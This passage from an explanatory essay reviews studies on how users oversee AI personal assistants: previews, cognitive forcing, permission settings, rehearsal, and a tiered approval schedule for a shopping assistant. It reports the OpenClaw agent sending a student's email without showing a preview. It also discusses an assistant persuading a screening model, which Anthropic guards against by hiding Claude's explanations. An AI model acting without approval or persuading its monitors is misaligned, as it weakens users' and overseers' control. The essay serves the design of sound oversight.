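All 20 students raised concerns that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One student said the agent "did a good job" but thought it was risky to let it send an email unchecked. Another had told it to send the email once it was written, but expected it to stop for a review first. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked before acting.

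Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people most want control over actions that others will see and that can't be undone, and that high stakes alone don't produce this reaction. The evidence on stakes is weak. The assignment task was supposed to have the highest stakes, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. The email got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect poorer work, but this explains less convincingly why people wanted to be asked far more for the email than for any other task.

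These results support setting permissions by kind of action rather than for the whole assistant. For example, the researchers describe an agent that always asks before sending an email, never asks before searching files, and asks once before writing them. The categories need to be fairly narrow. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants let the assistant always share travel data with a weather tool in 51% of cases, but in only 18% with a cloud drive that held documents such as passport scans. However, if the list of settings is long, users may choose the loosest option just to finish.

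Previews are harder to use when a task has many steps, since later steps may depend on the results of earlier ones. They are also approval requests, and someone who sees fifty a day may approve them without reading them. The students said they wanted previews, but the study didn't test whether they would have caught a mistake in one.

For some actions, the assistant only needs to notify the user. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file. They could have learned this from an activity log without having to approve anything.

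### Making people think before they accept

Designers can discourage users from approving by reflex with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users think before continuing, such as delaying the AI's recommendation or asking them to justify their decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such steps reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explaining its recommendations did. Explanations can even increase overreliance, because people may take them as a sign of competence instead of examining them.

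People liked the forcing steps less, and they tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and preferred less. A company that kept whichever version its users rated highest would therefore tend to remove the safeguard. The steps also helped more for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

A newer experiment suggests that the choice of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

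The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two questions offered no advantage and may have been harmful. But people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so asking users which safeguard they prefer could lead designers to choose the less effective one.

A question about assumptions suits a personal assistant because many of its mistakes come from applying an outdated preference. Before buying a child's school shoes, for instance, it could ask the parent whether the child still takes last year's size. But Ghosh and colleagues tested writing plans, and their results don't show whether people would still think about the question the hundredth time they saw it.

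A required approval step achieves little if users can pass it with one click. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, an AI tool that helps researchers review published studies. Users must approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants (35%) rated their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5.

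That doesn't show they would skip the checks. It was a single question about an attitude, and some people may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the compulsory ones. Nobody measured how accurate the summaries were, so the trust might have been deserved, although 15 minutes gave people little evidence to base it on.

Islam and colleagues recommend requiring more effort from users where a mistake would matter most, for example by making them open a cited source. A travel assistant could similarly have the user type in her departure date before it buys a non-refundable ticket. If the assistant has the wrong date, the two dates won't match, whereas she could click a "Confirm" button without noticing the error.

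### Showing doubt, showing failures and giving warnings

Forcing steps take effort every time, so it helps to know when they are worthwhile. A display of the assistant's confidence can show this if it gives separate figures for different kinds of task. Suppose an assistant makes 85 grocery purchases and gets 99% right, and makes 15 clothing purchases and gets 80% right. Its overall accuracy is 96%. If a check takes two minutes and a mistake takes half an hour to fix, the break-even error rate is 6.7%, as before, so a user who sees only the overall figure will check nothing. If she sees separate figures, she will check the clothing purchases, which takes 30 minutes and saves 90.

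The figures should come from checked results rather than the assistant's self-assessment, since an assistant that benefits from being used may have learned to sound sure. Anthropic takes a related precaution in auto mode by hiding Claude's explanations from the screening model, so that Claude can't persuade the screening model to approve something. The screening model did worse at catching actions that overstepped when it could read those explanations and the results returned by Claude's tools.

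Another way to make users more realistic about an assistant is to let them see it fail before they depend on it. Wu and colleagues gave each participant 20 permission questions, and in five of them the assistant asked for data it didn't need. On those five, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on the other 15, and 78.8% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0%. The researchers suspect that noticing mistakes made some people more cautious.

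The first of these changes is hard to interpret, because someone who answers five questions has fewer chances to choose "always" than someone who answers fifteen. Fewer questions can't explain the rise in refusals, but the questions with mistakes also contained more data that deserved a refusal. Neither result shows that people became more careful afterwards. A better training session would let users miss a realistic mistake, show them what they had missed, and then test them on different mistakes. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned to discount a bad assistant only when they found out that it had misled them.

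An assistant could also warn a user when she seems to rely on it too much, for instance when she approves a long email within a second. It could also tell a user who keeps redoing its work that it has got that work right fifty times. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose she approves 100 requests, five of them carelessly, and the software detects four of those five but also flags a tenth of her careful approvals. She gets about fourteen warnings, nine or ten of them undeserved, and would soon start dismissing them without reading them. If the assistant warns her only about the one request in ten where a mistake would be serious, she gets one or two warnings.

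### Predicting permissions and rehearsing the task

An assistant can ask for permission less often by predicting the user's answers. Wu and colleagues' model usually predicted people's settled answers correctly, but an assistant relying on even perfect predictions would overshare whenever the user would. The model also tended to follow the answers of similar people even when those answers were misleading.

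An assistant could more safely use these predictions to refuse requests for a user's data than to allow them. If it wrongly predicts that she would never share a passport scan, she has to answer one extra question, but if it wrongly predicts that she always would, a travel site gets a scan she didn't want to share.

Rehearsal lets users watch the assistant work, then set its rules before it takes any real action. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that invites speakers to a seminar series and schedules them. A rehearsal runs through weeks of correspondence in minutes, with AI models playing speakers who may reply late, ask to appear on Zoom or want the same date as someone else. The organiser reviews each plan and email. Her edits become rules and email templates, and the assistant uses her answers to unexpected requests to handle similar ones later.

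Ten people tried this on two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting the assistant send emails without approval rose from about 3 to 4.3 out of 7, and their reported reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75. Comfort did not rise significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant said these emails usually arise in situations the rules don't cover. Caution is sensible in those situations, and it fits the view that people learn where an assistant is likely to fail.

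Other results look more like complacency. The assistant flags requests that its rules don't cover, and one participant said they now skimmed the rest as a result. In a separate test, the component that decides what to flag was correct for about 93% of messages, so a user who skims could miss something important. Long and colleagues also followed two organisers planning real events, one of whom sent some of the longer emails without reading them to the end.

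The study had no comparison group, so the changes might have come from ordinary practice rather than rehearsal. It also didn't measure whether users caught errors. Each organiser rehearsed for at least two hours before inviting six to eleven speakers to a real event, and even then the real replies produced worse date conflicts than the simulated ones had. That time might be worthwhile for an organiser who could reuse the rules for years, but for a single event it could easily exceed the time saved.

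### A schedule for a shopping assistant

The illustrative schedule below combines several of these remedies for a household that orders groceries twice a week. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the amounts of money are only examples.

| Kind of purchase | At first | After 30 checked orders without a mistake | Checks that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat groceries, free to cancel for two hours | User approves a preview of each order | Assistant buys alone, up to $40 an order and $100 a week | One order in five, at random |
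| New household items with free returns | User approves a preview that states the main assumption | Assistant buys alone, up to $25 an order and $50 a week | One order in three, at random |
| First order from a shop that would receive the user's card or address | User approves a preview | No change | Every order |
| Non-refundable tickets, subscriptions and gifts sent to other people | User approves a preview and types in the date, price or address herself | No change | Every order |

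Parts of this have some experimental support. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to approve an action that others would see and that they couldn't undo. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on AI plans for writing, though the preview here only states the assumption and doesn't ask about it. Typing in a date extends cognitive forcing to a case these experiments didn't cover. The spending limits, random checks and resets are based on arithmetic, not on trials with shoppers.

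Each kind of purchase has its own count of successful checks, because thirty good grocery orders are little evidence that the assistant can choose a lamp. By the 3/n rule, a failure rate of nearly 10% is still plausible after thirty checks without an error, so the assistant gets more freedom only where mistakes cost little. At that rate, it would get one grocery order wrong about every five weeks. If the user notices within two hours, she can cancel the order, and if she doesn't, she loses at most $40. A household that buys three non-refundable tickets a year would need ten years to check thirty of them, so under the schedule the assistant never buys those on its own.

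The shopping software should randomly select which orders the user checks, so that neither her mood nor the assistant affects the selection. These checks keep her familiar with the assistant's work, but they build its record slowly. At two grocery orders a week, checking one in five takes about a year and a half to produce thirty more results. A user who wants to raise the limits sooner has to check more orders.

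Random checks also catch mistakes too slowly after an update to the AI model. Suppose the update makes the assistant get one order in five wrong, and the user recognises 80% of the mistakes she looks at. If she keeps checking one order in five, she has a 28% chance of catching a mistake in the next ten orders. If she previews all ten, the chance is 83%. The assistant should therefore go back to previews for the first ten orders of each kind after an update. If she finds a mistake, the assistant restarts its count of thirty.

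When the user's life changes, the reset should cover only what the change affects. A new diet affects grocery purchases but not lamps, while a drop in income should lower every spending limit. The user may forget to mention such a change, so the assistant should ask when it sees a sign of one, such as a new delivery address.

All of this fails if she approves the ten previews without reading them. The software could test for that by adding a false preview, such as an order for forty litres of milk, and never sending that order to the shop. If she approves it, the assistant should keep showing her previews, because her approval of the other ten is poor evidence that they were right.
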